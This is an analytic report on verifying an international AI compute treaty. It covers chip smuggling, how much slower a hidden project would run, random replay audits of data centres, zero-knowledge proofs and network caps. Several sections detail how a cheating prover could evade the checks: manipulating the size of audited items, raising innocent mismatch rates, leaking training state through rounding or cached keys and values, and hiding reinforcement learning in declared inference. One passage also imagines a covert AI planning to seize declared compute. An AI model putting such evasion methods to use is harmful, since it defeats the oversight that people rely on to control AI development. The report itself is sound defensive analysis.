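Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have tried to get around them. Their record is about the closest thing to real evidence on how many chips a determined buyer can divert.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that significantly undermines US export controls. In one case, The Cipher Brief reports, Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the operation. The US has seized over $50 million in hardware and cash from the wider network.

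In March 2026 US prosecutors alleged a much bigger scheme. They accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of arranging to smuggle $2.5 billion of AI servers to China through Southeast Asia, using fake documents and dummy servers, according to Dear Hueman, a website that summarises the charges.

At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the Hao case comes to 4,000 to 5,300 chips, about 1% of the 500,000 in the scenario. The alleged Super Micro scheme would come to roughly 62,000 to 83,000 chips. China would need six to eight schemes of that size to reach 500,000, or 18 to 24 to reach the median of 1.5 million. Smugglers would presumably get more H100e for the same money by 2029, so a few very large schemes, or many medium ones, might be enough.

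The cases prosecutors know about don't show how much smuggling there is in total. If these two cases were half of everything smuggled, the total would be between 130,000 and 180,000 chips. If they were a tenth, it would be 660,000 to 890,000. Supplying the scenario's project through smuggling would be very hard if the lower estimate is right, but if the higher one is right, smugglers have already moved more chips than the project needs.

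The buyers have sometimes made little effort to hide. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US research group that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and finds that universities and research institutions are a key channel for restricted chips. Analysts could find these purchases because the institutions left contracts behind. A covert military project would not put its orders out to tender, so the university purchases are weak evidence of how easily a verifier would find the project's.

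The smuggling record probably makes Plan A look worse than it should in two respects. First, the US enforces its export rules against buyers whose government opposes those rules, and it has no right to inspect anything in China. Under Plan A, both governments would have agreed to a count of chips, chip makers would have to open their records, and unlicensed chips would be illegal in China too. Second, the smugglers had an easier task than the covert project, because nobody had to hide the chips from satellites or inspectors once they arrived.

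If a company can show an auditor a room of convincing dummy servers while the real machines are elsewhere, counting chips is not enough. The auditor also has to make the machines do a calculation that only real chips could finish in the time allowed.

### How much slower a small project would be

The group argues that a small hidden stock can be tolerated because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need a lot of compute. The version of the further-research post published as the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a best guess that if developers had a tenth of the compute for research and development, the "intelligence explosion" would go six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The "intelligence explosion" is the period when AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, which speeds up progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing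 how fast software is improving today.

The effect is smaller than the cut in compute because progress also depends on other things. For example, researchers with fewer chips can drop their least promising experiments first.

The hidden 500,000 H100e would be about 1/200 of the 100 million that the rest of the world uses for research. The group's guess covers a tenfold cut, so a figure for a 200-fold cut has to be an extrapolation. If every further tenfold cut slowed progress by the same factor, then a project with $k$ times less compute would be slower by

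$$s = 6^{\log_{10} k}.$$

For $k = 200$ this gives about 60, with a range of 18 to 120 if 6 is replaced by 3.5 and 8. We can apply the same formula to the other estimates if we take 200 million H100e as the world total and assume that the covert project uses all of its chips for research.

| Hidden compute | H100e | Share of the world's research compute | Times slower (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval (0.1%) | 200,000 | 1/500 | 130 (30 to 270) |
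| Scenario branch | 500,000 | 1/200 | 60 (18 to 120) |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 1/67 | 26 (10 to 44) |
| Top of the interval (1.4%) | 2.8 million | 1/36 | 16 (7 to 25) |

The formula could easily be wrong when extrapolated this far from the original guess. A project below some size may be unable to run certain experiments at all, which would make it even slower than in the table. It would be faster than in the table if researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, which may turn out to be the case.

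The choice of comparison matters about as much. Dividing by 100 million compares the covert project with all the world's AI developers combined. If the leading company had a fifth of that research compute, or 20 million H100e, the covert project would have 1/40 as many chips as that company and be about 18 times slower.

This may help to explain the dates in the scenario. A commenter on the announcement was "baffled" that the Chinese project seemed to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. In the group's account of an unrestrained race, developers reach it in 2031, only a year or so after the pause takes full effect, and the commenter asked why one year of work should take the covert project more than ten. An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project has far less of it. On these dates the project is about 14 times slower than the race, which is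 close to the figure of 18 and well short of 60. Some of the difference may be due to published research, since the covert project can read what the legal developers discover.

The longer the project takes, the more chances the verifier has to find it. If the verifier had a 10% chance of finding the project each year, the project would have a 23% chance of staying hidden for 14 years. At 5% a year, that chance would be 49%. The author who answered the baffled commenter says the group thinks the US would very probably find a project of that size even without new technology. In the scenario, confidence is higher by 2040, partly because of lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without exposing its secrets.

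So the count at the start can miss some chips, as long as the hidden stock is small enough that the project is still unfinished when someone talks or an analyst happens to find it. Slow progress and eventual exposure also led to a good outcome in Iraq, but only after a war.

### Earlier diversion, new chips, stolen models and published algorithms

The supplement's estimate is for a diversion that begins one year before the deal. An earlier start would help China only to a limited degree, because the world's stock of chips grows so fast that most of it is always new. Suppose the stock doubles every year and China diverts the same share of each year's production. If diverting chips for one year yields 1.5 million H100e, starting a year earlier adds 750,000 and a year before that adds 375,000, so the total can never exceed 3 million. At 3 million, the formula gives a project about 15 times slower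 than the rest of the world, compared with 26 times slower for the median.

Assuming that China takes a constant share of chips may favor the verifier too much. Several years before a deal, nobody is preparing for an inventory, and records may be poor enough for China to take a larger share easily. Governments that want the option of a treaty later could start keeping good sales records now, which would cost little even if no treaty followed.

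In reply to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, an author says that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins deep into the intelligence explosion, for example once AI can do all the coding for AI research. The scenario starts a year before that point. A later start leaves less work for a covert project to finish. If the remaining work would take the whole field a year at full speed, a project that is 26 times slower needs 26 years. If it would take the field three months, the project needs six and a half years.

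Secret chip production would matter more than an earlier start, because it would let the project grow. The project might also need it just to keep going. One commenter on the announcement believes that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of them failed each year, about 160,000 of 500,000 chips would be left after five years and 54,000 after ten. A hidden factory that made 100,000 H100e a year could keep the stock at 500,000. A large declared factory could hide the same annual output by understating its yield by one percentage point, so China might not need a hidden factory.

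Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that China is seeking to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain. The hardest part is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. A commenter on the AI 2040 announcement cites press reports that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype in 2025. It had not yet made any working chips, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. This account is second-hand, and a prototype is still far from mass production. But Plan A begins around 2029 or 2030, so the verifier can't assume that every advanced chip in China came through a company it can audit.

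If the covert project stole a model's weights, it could skip much of the work. Running a finished model takes far less compute than developing one, so a small stock of chips is more useful to a project with a stolen model than to one building its own. Suppose the declared companies reach AI at the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and the covert project steals it. The project would then need its few chips only for the remaining development beyond that level. If that would take the whole field one month at full speed, a project 60 times slower would finish in five years.

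In the scenario, the two governments resume larger training runs in January 2030, after quickly becoming confident that they can prevent such theft. The AI Futures Project says the date isn't essential, since the governments could stay paused for longer if they lacked that confidence. But they have to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. The group also wants better limits on what a cheater could gain from distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A covert project could do this with ordinary access to a public service, so guarding the weights wouldn't stop it.

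Algorithms are the easiest thing for the covert project to get, because the plan requires companies to share their research with everyone, though not their model weights. The scenario calls this "total research transparency". It is meant to make companies spend less on finding better algorithms, since they couldn't keep the results to themselves. Progress would then come mainly from larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that the covert project couldn't easily use, such as methods that work only at very large scale.

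It isn't clear that this would slow algorithmic progress enough. A commenter on the announcement reports that one of the plan's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because transparency alone can't be relied on to produce it. If published advances made every chip ten times as productive, the hidden 500,000 would do the work of 5 million, and the formula's 60 would fall to about 10.

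A critic commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* takes this much further. He starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, which would let 1.5 million H100e do the work of 1.5 to 6 million brains. He worries that the project could run a simulated brain at a hundred times normal speed, give it 25 simulated years of education in three months, and then train thousands of copies in different fields. An author replied that this argument favours Plan A's approach of letting compute grow while holding algorithms back, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. The critic then asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms by itself.

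Nobody in the exchange answers that question well. Nobody knows how to build the simulated brain he describes, and the estimate of one petaflop is very uncertain. But if a method that efficient exists and a small team could find it, counting chips to within 1% wouldn't make anyone safe. The group is betting that most important advances need large experiments. Another commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but doesn't explain where the number comes from.

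Some critics would rather keep the research secret. A commenter on the announcement wants AI researchers to have security clearances and face criminal penalties for sharing what they learn, and wants the United States and China to keep officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. This secrecy might keep the algorithm from terrorists and small companies, but it would do little to stop a covert state project.

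### Whether China would bother

One commenter on the announcement thinks neither power would want to cheat on such a deal, because both would have signed it out of genuine fear of AI. Another replied that fear only affects how strict the agreed limit is, and that each side would still gain an advantage by going slightly beyond it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes act honourably and keep promises that don't serve their immediate interests. That is true, but it is hard to design a treaty that relies on it.

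A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that cheating is much more likely than 10%, because the deal slows America down and so China wins whatever happens if it signs and runs a covert project. Signing does seem to benefit China, and Alexander similarly expects it to sign because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. But China gets this benefit whether or not it cheats, and would lose it if the US found a covert project and returned to racing. The more China values a slower America, the more it risks by running a covert project, which would have well under 1% of the world's compute and might need more than a decade to finish.

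Chinese leaders would have more reason to hide chips if they expected the deal to collapse anyway. A hidden project would serve as insurance, and they would lose less by getting caught. The US might reason the same way, and it starts with far more chips to hide.

### Stopping chip production

Plan A allows the world's compute to keep growing under supervision. Several critics think this is a mistake and would rather shut down the factories. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes destroying much of the existing compute, the plants that make advanced chips, and the EUV machines, and breaking up the teams that know how to build them. If the deal later failed, he expects that rebuilding everything and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

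He thinks covert projects would be weak in such a world. Their chips would wear out and they couldn't buy new ones. He puts the chance that spies would uncover a project at over 70%, and expects countries that had blown up their own factories to be quite willing to bomb it. Even a project that built a very capable AI would have to use it to gain power over other countries. If that meant building robots and drone armies, the rest of the world would notice, because nobody else would have any.

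One of the scenario's authors replied that this kind of plan might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project could matter more under it. A project with 100,000 chips gives a state little advantage while its rivals have hundreds of millions, but it might be the most advanced in the world if they have dismantled theirs. The author imagines the project improving its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold through the 2030s while talks on restarting AI drag on, until it is a few years from automating AI research.

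In a simple example, a covert project starts with 500,000 hidden H100e, compared with 200 million declared, and a fifth of its remaining chips fail each year. After five years it has about 160,000. If the declared stock has doubled every year, it has reached 6.4 billion, and those 160,000 equal roughly 1/40,000 of it. If the two governments have instead scrapped 99% of the declared chips and kept the remaining 2 million in working order, the same 160,000 equal about 1/12 of the declared stock.

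Whether stopping chip production is better depends on what makes a covert project dangerous. If the project might build something uncontrollable, stopping production is better because it keeps the project from replacing its chips and leaves fewer published advances for it to use. How many chips other countries own hardly matters in that case. If the danger is that one state gains a decisive lead, a large supervised stock of chips offers some protection, since the other states can respond with far more compute.

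The supervised compute is also a risk. The researcher Tom Davidson has called it "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn it to the forbidden research if the deal broke down. The commenter who wants to dismantle the factories adds that a covert project with a better AI could use that AI to plan how to seize a few percent of the declared compute and the robots that go with it. Without large data centres, there would be nothing comparable to seize.

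Another commenter thinks that social factors would also shrink the stock of hidden chips during a long halt. Leaders and staff change, some of them have second thoughts, and owners may be tempted to sell if a government offers to buy their chips back. The group's author does not think it is obvious which plan is better. A halt would at least be simpler for inspectors, because any newly made advanced chip would prove a violation. Under Plan A, they would have to find a few hundred thousand unlicensed chips among hundreds of millions of licensed ones.

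## Random replay of computations in declared data centres

A complete count of chips would show the verifier where they are, but not what their owners do with them. Random replay is one of the main proposals for checking how the chips are used. The prover keeps a record of what a declared data centre computes, the verifier picks a few items from the record at random, and a separate machine reruns them to check whether the outputs match the declared ones. Tax audits work in much the same way, since tax offices examine only a few returns closely but no taxpayer knows in advance which ones.

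Plan A relies on replay. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, sets out a detailed design. It assumes the opponent is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has hackers as good as any in the world.

### From recorded traffic to a verdict

A user's request enters a group of a few hundred chips through a network cable, and the answer leaves by the same cable. A network tap on the cable computes hashes of everything that passes. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a piece of data, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same hash. The verifier and the prover both receive the hashes. The verifier can't read the traffic from them, but it can detect whether the prover has altered its record of the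 traffic.

The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list that matches stretches of traffic to particular requests and answers. The manifest commits the prover to pairs of inputs and outputs. The prover also computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the verifier's tap has sent out only those hashes.

Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed auditing room inside the prover's data centre. The prover has to supply the traffic behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the computation. Cankaya wants at least three separate sets of computers to repeat it: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if their results agree.

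A check can fail in several ways. If the prover can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its hash, the prover fails outright. If the replay gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the program or equipment may have malfunctioned, and someone has to investigate. If the computers in the room disagree, the check gives no verdict, and both sides have to find out why.

Replay mainly serves Baker and colleagues' subgoal 1.A, verifying that declared uses are accurate. If the tap has missed nothing, replay also helps detect hidden uses of a declared cluster (2.A), because the prover has to account for all the data that left the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for these two subgoals and excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

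### Whose machine does the replay

Neither side trusts the other's chips, so it matters who supplies the replay server. In "trusted" replay, the verifier trusts the server and can use it to inspect the program, including the model's weights, and see what kind of work the program does. But this means a rival state's machine handles the prover's secrets. A strict limit on how fast data can leave the room protects the weights because they are so large. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a page describing a new training method would take less than a minute.

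Even if the verifier has the program, it may not be able to tell whether the program trains a model. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a perfect test for every possible program, and the prover can write deliberately confusing code. One of Plan A's authors avoids the problem with a list of approved inference programs and models, so the verifier only has to check that the program is on the list.

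In "untrusted" replay, the prover supplies the machine. The prover's secrets stay on its own hardware, but the verifier sees only hashes and what can be observed from outside, such as how much data went in and came out. Cankaya proposes a compromise in which a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted machine but withholds the output that the prover claimed. A rigged machine then has no answer to copy and can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

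### The sampling formula

Suppose the verifier replays a share $p$ of all computations, and call a computation illicit if the declared program would not reproduce its output from the declared input. Each illicit computation escapes with probability $1-p$. If the prover runs $n$ of them and the verifier's choices are independent, all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

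$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

A writer on the forum LessWrong worked through an example in July 2026. The replay server has 1% of the data centre's computing capacity, and each replay costs ten times as much as the original because the server has to run code written for the prover's chips. It can therefore repeat one computation in 1,000. On average, the first catch comes with the 1,000th illicit computation, though the chance of a catch by then is only about 63%. For a target chance $P$, the formula gives

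$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is 2,995 illicit computations for 95% and 4,603 for 99%.

The harm that 1,000 illicit computations can do depends on their size. Suppose the agreement caps each one at $2\times10^{17}$ operations, roughly what a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs to process a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). A thousand would total $2\times10^{20}$ operations. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would need 500 million such computations, and the chance that all of them would escape detection is effectively zero.

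### What a larger budget buys

The share $p$ is not a fixed property of the system. If the verifier can do $R$ replays and the prover runs $N$ computations, then $p = R/N$, and about $N/R$ illicit computations pass before the first expected catch. If the prover expands its data centres tenfold and the verifier's capacity stays the same, the prover can cheat ten times as much at the same risk. With a million replays, the figures are:

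| Computations the prover runs | Illicit ones before an expected catch | For a 95% chance of a catch | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Cankaya presents the same statistics more optimistically. If 3,000 random checks find nothing illicit, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the work is illicit, however large the fleet. But 0.1% of a billion computations is a million, and 0.1% of ten billion is ten million. A forbidden training run needs a certain amount of computing regardless of the prover's total, so the verifier should care about the absolute number of illicit computations.

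Even so, the prover has to spend far more to gain an advantage than the verifier has to spend to cancel it. A prover with $40 billion of chips has to buy and declare another $360 billion worth to get its tenfold increase. If the replay server costs 1% as much as the data centre, the verifier can restore the original odds for another $3.6 billion. The agreement could also require every data centre to pay for replay capacity equal to 1% of its own, so that the verifier's capacity grows with the prover's. A verifier that accepted a fixed number of replays would lose this advantage, much as the IAEA's frozen budget had to cover a growing amount of nuclear material.

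A prover could try to raise $N$ by splitting its honest work into tiny pieces. Smaller pieces also take less computing to replay, so this helps the prover only if every check has a fixed overhead. The verifier can respond by sampling pieces with probability proportional to the computing they used.

The prover in the example would have to outgrow the verifier by a factor of 500,000 to get 500 million capped computations past it before expecting to be caught. No state can do that, so a rich prover would do better to spend its money undermining the assumptions behind the formula.

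### Breaking the assumptions

$p$ is zero for any traffic that bypasses the tap, because the verifier can't sample what it never recorded. The formula therefore doesn't cover side channels or undeclared sites.

The prover also must not be able to predict which computations the verifier will replay. The verifier therefore has to choose them after it holds the hashes, using random numbers that the prover can't foresee, such as dice rolls. Of the method's assumptions, this one comes closest to holding however much the prover spends. Money doesn't help the prover guess the numbers, although it might buy an insider or a hidden flaw in an electronic random number generator. If both sides contribute numbers and commit to them before the draw, the result stays unpredictable as long as at least one side's contribution is honest.

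The size of each item is easier to manipulate, because the prover writes the manifest. If the prover could group a month of forbidden work into one item, $n$ would be 1 and the chance of detection would be 0.1%, whereas the same work split into a million items would almost certainly be detected. A commenter on Cankaya's post worries about this kind of influence, since the prover seems to have a say in the sampling protocol, the grouping of traffic and the permitted number of faults. The verifier needs a cap on the size of each item and a grouping rule that both sides agree on before the traffic exists.

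The formula also assumes that one catch is enough, but a government might want more evidence before it abandons a treaty. If it waits for ten catches, the prover can expect to run 10,000 illicit computations instead of 1,000, and would have to run about 15,700 for the verifier to have a 95% chance of catching ten. The verifier can use the prover's records to check a computation long after it was run, but a late catch won't deter a prover that keeps what it gained.

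A wealthy state can also practise, which the formula leaves out. Cankaya accepts that an attacker could build a copy of the whole verification system and rehearse in secret until an attack worked reliably. In the real data centre, the attacker would still have to get past every layer each time, and to make the verifier's equipment produce plausible false records, because missing hashes would attract attention at once.

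### Innocent mismatches

The assumption that a mismatch means cheating is the hardest to defend. Computers round numbers, and rounding makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the machine adds from the left, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. An AI chip does a huge number of additions, in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it processes together. A tiny difference can change which token a model picks, and therefore the rest of its output.

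Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that this problem is solvable for inference. On Nvidia hardware, a replay can match the original bit for bit if the prover records the chip model, exact weights, software versions, batch sizes and the way the chips divide the work. The prover also has to avoid "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not optimised for speed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a much longer list of things to record, including the state of caches and the other requests in the batch, and warns that even recording all of them doesn't guarantee a match.

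Training is harder to replay. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of intervals of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using matching chips and software. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. This tolerance reduces false alarms, but it also lets the prover freely alter the computation within that limit.

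A commenter on Cankaya's post thinks that requiring deterministic computation is far too demanding, because every library, compiler and data pipeline has to behave identically every time, one random component spoils the result, and any software update may break it. The commenter also thinks the requirement would burden honest users and give them a reason to move serious work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the inference code for its V4 model fully deterministic for its own reasons. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where every step depends on the state left by the previous one. ReplayAudit binds complete checkpoints into the record so that a verifier can start from the middle of a training run, but nobody has shown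 this at the scale of a frontier model.

Even rare innocent mismatches make illicit computations much harder to identify. Suppose the prover runs a billion computations, the verifier replays a million, and one replay in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons. An honest prover will produce about 100 mismatches. If a dishonest prover adds 20,000 illicit computations, the sample will include about 20 of them, and the total will rise to about 120. By the formula, the verifier has almost certainly replayed at least one illicit computation, but it can't tell which of the 120 mismatches are illicit.

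Chance typically moves an expected count of 100 up or down by about 10. If the verifier raises the alarm at 120 or more, it will wrongly accuse an honest prover in about 3% of audits and catch this cheat only about half the time. With monthly audits, an honest prover would face at least one false accusation in roughly three years out of ten. Raising the threshold to 130 would cut false alarms to about 0.2% of audits, but the cheat would escape four times out of five.

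More generally, if a share $q$ of replays fails innocently, the count varies by about $\sqrt{qR}$. To stand out by three times that amount, the illicit share of all computations has to be about

$$f = 3\sqrt{q/R}.$$

In the example this is 30,000 illicit computations out of a billion. With no innocent mismatches, 3,000 would be enough to give the verifier a 95% chance of detecting the cheating. Innocent mismatches also mean that the verifier needs four times as many replays, rather than twice as many, to halve the amount of cheating that can go undetected.

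The prover can make this worse on purpose. If it runs older chips and neglects maintenance until innocent failures are ten times as common, about 95,000 illicit computations would fit beneath the same threshold. That costs little compared with a covert training project. If the verifier estimates the normal failure rate from the prover's first year of records, it will also count any cheating during that year as normal. The verifier would do better to measure the rate on equipment it runs itself.

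Investigators can examine each mismatch, and some will have an obvious cause. But a well-funded prover will try to make its illicit outputs look like ordinary faults. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The two sides would have to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps of that procedure.

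Faults also worry the prover, because the verifier could leak information by deliberately making its equipment fail, one bit per failure. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults to allow before either becomes suspicious. This would protect an honest prover from false accusations, but it would also protect a dishonest one.

### The dispute over covert adversaries

Cankaya claims that it takes far fewer resources to defend against a covert adversary than an openly malicious one, because a prover that wants to stay hidden loses if a single attempt fails, whereas an open attacker can keep trying. The verifier can therefore sample sparsely and add layers of checks until cheating isn't worth the risk. It can also recheck old records with better software, so the prover has to fool future checks as well as current ones.

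One commenter on the post doubts this if detection depends on "inspector agents", AI systems that would read the sampled records and judge whether the use was allowed. The commenter argues that such agents would probably flag a lot of innocent work, and that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to disregard them. Another commenter adds that the prover doesn't have to avoid the sample if it stays within the normal level of false alarms, which the verifier would get used to ignoring. This commenter thinks the problem can't be left to diplomats, since the detector's error rate limits what any investigation could establish.

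The two sides are partly talking about different checks. A verifier can get an exact answer when checking whether an approved model produced a certain output, and if innocent mismatches are rare enough, a single mismatch is strong evidence of a violation. Cankaya's claim is convincing for that check. But his design is also meant to detect approved models put to forbidden uses, which he considers the most difficult violation to detect, and this requires interpreting what the work was for. If an inspector agent wrongly flags even 1% of a million samples, the verifier has 10,000 false flags to review. The critics have the better argument on this check. Negotiators can therefore make verification cheaper by choosing rules that a machine can check exactly, such as a list of approved models or a limit on computing.

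A third objection is that declared work can pass every replay and still contribute to covert training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour what succeeded. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could generate these attempts on the 95% of its chips under verification and use the other 5% for covert training. The developer would declare the inference accurately, so replay would find no discrepancy. The hidden 5% is more than three times the upper end of Plan A's estimate for hidden chips, but a smaller hidden share might still be useful. A list of approved weights would hinder this scheme, because the covert trainers would want the declared chips to run each new version of the model.

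### Limiting the data and computing in each item

A verifier using untrusted replay can't read the program, so it needs some outward property that inference has and training lacks. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose one. A workload is compartmentalised if the prover can divide its traffic into pairs of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ such that

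$$|x_i| \le a, \qquad |y_i| \le b, \qquad \text{cost}(x_i \to y_i) \le c.$$

The first two conditions limit the size of each input and output, and the third limits the computation needed to produce the output from the input. Every computation starts from the same frozen copy of the model and its inference code, which the prover has committed to in advance.

Ordinary inference fits easily. A request of a million tokens is only about 2 megabytes, and that plus the frozen copy is enough to reproduce the answer. Training doesn't fit, one of the paper's authors explained in a comment on LessWrong, because a run on a trillion tokens, which is small by present standards, needs about a million times as much input and computing as one such answer.

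The prover could try to divide the run into steps that each stay below the limits. But each training step starts from the weights and other running totals that the previous step produced, which aren't part of the frozen copy. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these come to perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes, up to ten million times the 2-megabyte input limit. Even compressed a thousandfold, they would exceed it thousands of times over.

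This fixes the weakness in item size, and extra chips don't help the prover get round it, because a bigger data centre still has to keep each item small. Extra talent might help the prover, though. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. But a rich state could set its best researchers to finding a counterexample, and it would not publish one. The LessWrong writer who gave the July example found the proposal promising but had not yet worked out whether it succeeds.

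The frozen copy also has to change when a company legitimately releases a new model. If the rules allow an update every hour, a prover might bring in its training state as a series of updates. Reinforcement learning also remains a problem, because each attempt at a task is a small, self-contained computation that satisfies all three limits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that it ran an approved kind of program without handing over the weights. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows a secret $w$ for which a public calculation $C(x,w)$ gives the output $y$, and reveals nothing more about $w$. Here $x$ might be a request, $y$ the answer and $w$ the weights. The verifier would no longer need a replay server with access to the prover's secrets.

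The usual objection to proofs is that they take too much computing. In the LessWrong writer's experiments on tiny models, a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. But proofs, like replays, can be limited to a random sample. If the prover sets aside 0.1% of its computing for them, a millionfold overhead still allows a proof for one token in every billion. The verifier picks the tokens after the model has produced them, and on average about a billion false tokens would pass before one was caught.

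The writer's first estimate of the resulting leak, a few gigabytes, was too low because it assumed that each false step could carry only one token. A language model also produces "keys and values" at each step, intermediate results that it stores for later steps, and in a false step these could carry hidden information too. At a rough 30 kilobytes per step for Kimi K3, a billion false steps would carry about 30 terabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte at eight bits each, so 30 terabytes could hold about 30 full-sized updates. An ordinary training run exchanges many thousands of updates, although a prover could compress them.

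One of Plan A's authors, who had consulted specialists, raised a different problem. They said a proof of one token has to cover every earlier token in the conversation, which takes about 10,000 times as much computation when the average context is 10,000 tokens. The LessWrong writer answered that the prover could publish hashes of the stored keys and values and then prove only the sampled step. The exchange didn't settle the question, but the answer may make little difference to the size of the leak. If the specialists are right, the prover has enough compute to prove only one token in ten trillion. Each proof would also cover the keys and values, though, so a false step could carry only one token, or two to three bytes. The leak again comes to roughly 20 to 30 terabytes.

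Cankaya is also optimistic about sampled proofs. He starts from zkLLM, a published system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip can make about 108 proofs a day, so 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 of the fleet's 17 billion daily requests. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could rule out with 95% confidence that more than 0.028% of requests were illicit. That limit still allows nearly 5 million illicit requests a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much chip time, so the same limit would require 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet.

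These proofs work on whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. A system can imitate the chip's rounding exactly, as the LessWrong writer did, or prove a whole-number version of the model, which was about ten times faster in the same experiments. But the whole-number version sometimes favours different tokens from the original, and the verifier has to allow for this. The writer estimates that a prover could use the allowance to send about 0.3 bits of hidden information per token. If Cankaya's 17 billion daily requests averaged 1,000 tokens of output each, that would be over 600 gigabytes a day. Checking more samples wouldn't stop this, because every proof would pass.

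Methods that require less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to the full trace of a computation and then opens a small number of entries for inspection. This can detect a switch to a model that behaves very differently, but it isn't designed to catch a subtle change. The paper also gives a method for settling a dispute between two servers when at least one is honest. The number of steps it takes grows with the logarithm of the model's size. Something similar might help when the computers in Cankaya's auditing room disagree.

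Most of this work concerns inference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that zero-knowledge proofs could also cover frontier training. They disagree with recent governance studies that call the technique promising but impractical at that scale.

A proof is also only as good as the mathematical description of the computation behind it. The same Plan A author notes that proof systems have a record of omitting a necessary condition from these descriptions, which lets a prover prove false statements undetected. A state with good mathematicians could search for such a gap in private. If it found one, its false proofs would pass however many the verifier demanded.

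## Network taps, bandwidth limits and memory wipes

Besides using replay and proofs to try to establish which program ran, a verifier can make declared chips physically bad at training, whatever program they run. In Plan A, inspectors do this by removing the fast network between racks, capping the speed of the remaining one, recording everything that crosses it, and regularly wiping each rack's memory. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and Nvidia's recent ones hold 72 chips joined by very fast internal links. The measures leave those links intact, so each rack is still powerful, but it can exchange little data with other racks.

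### Capping the network between racks

AI data centres usually have two networks. The backend carries the large exchanges between racks during training, while the frontend carries users' requests and answers and is sometimes used to load a model. Removing the backend alone would do little, because the frontend can also carry far more data than text requires. One rough estimate puts the backend at about 4 terabytes a second per rack and the frontend at about 1 terabyte a second per rack. The verifier therefore has to slow the frontend as well.

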